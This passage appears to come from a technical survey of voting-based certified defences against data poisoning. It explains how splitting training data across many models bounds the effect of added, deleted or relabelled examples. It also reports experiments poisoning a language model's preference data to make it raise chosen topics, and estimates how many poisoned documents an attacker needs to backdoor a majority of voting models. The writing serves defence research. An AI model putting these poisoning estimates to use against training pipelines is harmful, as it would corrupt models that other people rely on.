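This voting method is close to a median of means. Adding or deleting one example changes one part, so it changes at most one vote, and each changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two. If the winning class leads by more than 2m votes, no set of m additions and deletions can change the prediction. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

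For handwritten digits, the method certifies at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images. A prediction needs a lead of over 1,000 votes to survive 500 changes, so the method needs more than 1,000 classifiers, and each one learns from fewer than 60 of the 60,000 training images. That is enough for digits, which are easy to classify. On a harder set of images, the method certifies half of the test images against 20 arbitrary changes. A version designed for wrong labels certifies half of them against 176 changed labels.

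Later work tightens the count. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into kd smaller parts, where d is now a chosen whole number, and sends each part to d of kd overlapping training sets, which requires training d times as many models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyzes the networks themselves to calculate the worst that changed labels can do, instead of assuming, as a plain vote count does, that a single bad example always gives the attacker control of its classifier.

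Voting can resist much more poisoning in practice than its guarantee covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) poisoned 10% of a preference data set to make a one-billion-parameter language model bring up particular topics. With 20 models voting on each token, the attack's success rate fell from 35.7% to 1.5% for one topic and from 24.3% to 1.6% for another. The certificate can't explain these drops, because with 20 votes it covers at most nine bad examples for a single token, and here every model had bad examples in its share of the data.

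The constant number of poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would help the defender here. If each of 20 models needs about 250 poisoned documents, an attacker who wants a majority has to backdoor 11 models, which takes about 2,750 documents even if the attacker can choose which model trains on each document.

Voting leaves each model with only part of the training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs n clean examples to learn, the largest number of bad examples that a data set of N can tolerate is proportional to N/n. If that is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Digit recognition has plenty of data to spare, because N is much larger than n. Large language models have very little, because their developers size them to use all the data. If the 260 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter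 model were split among 20 voting models, each would get 13 billion, enough for a model of 650 million parameters by the same rule of 20 tokens per parameter.
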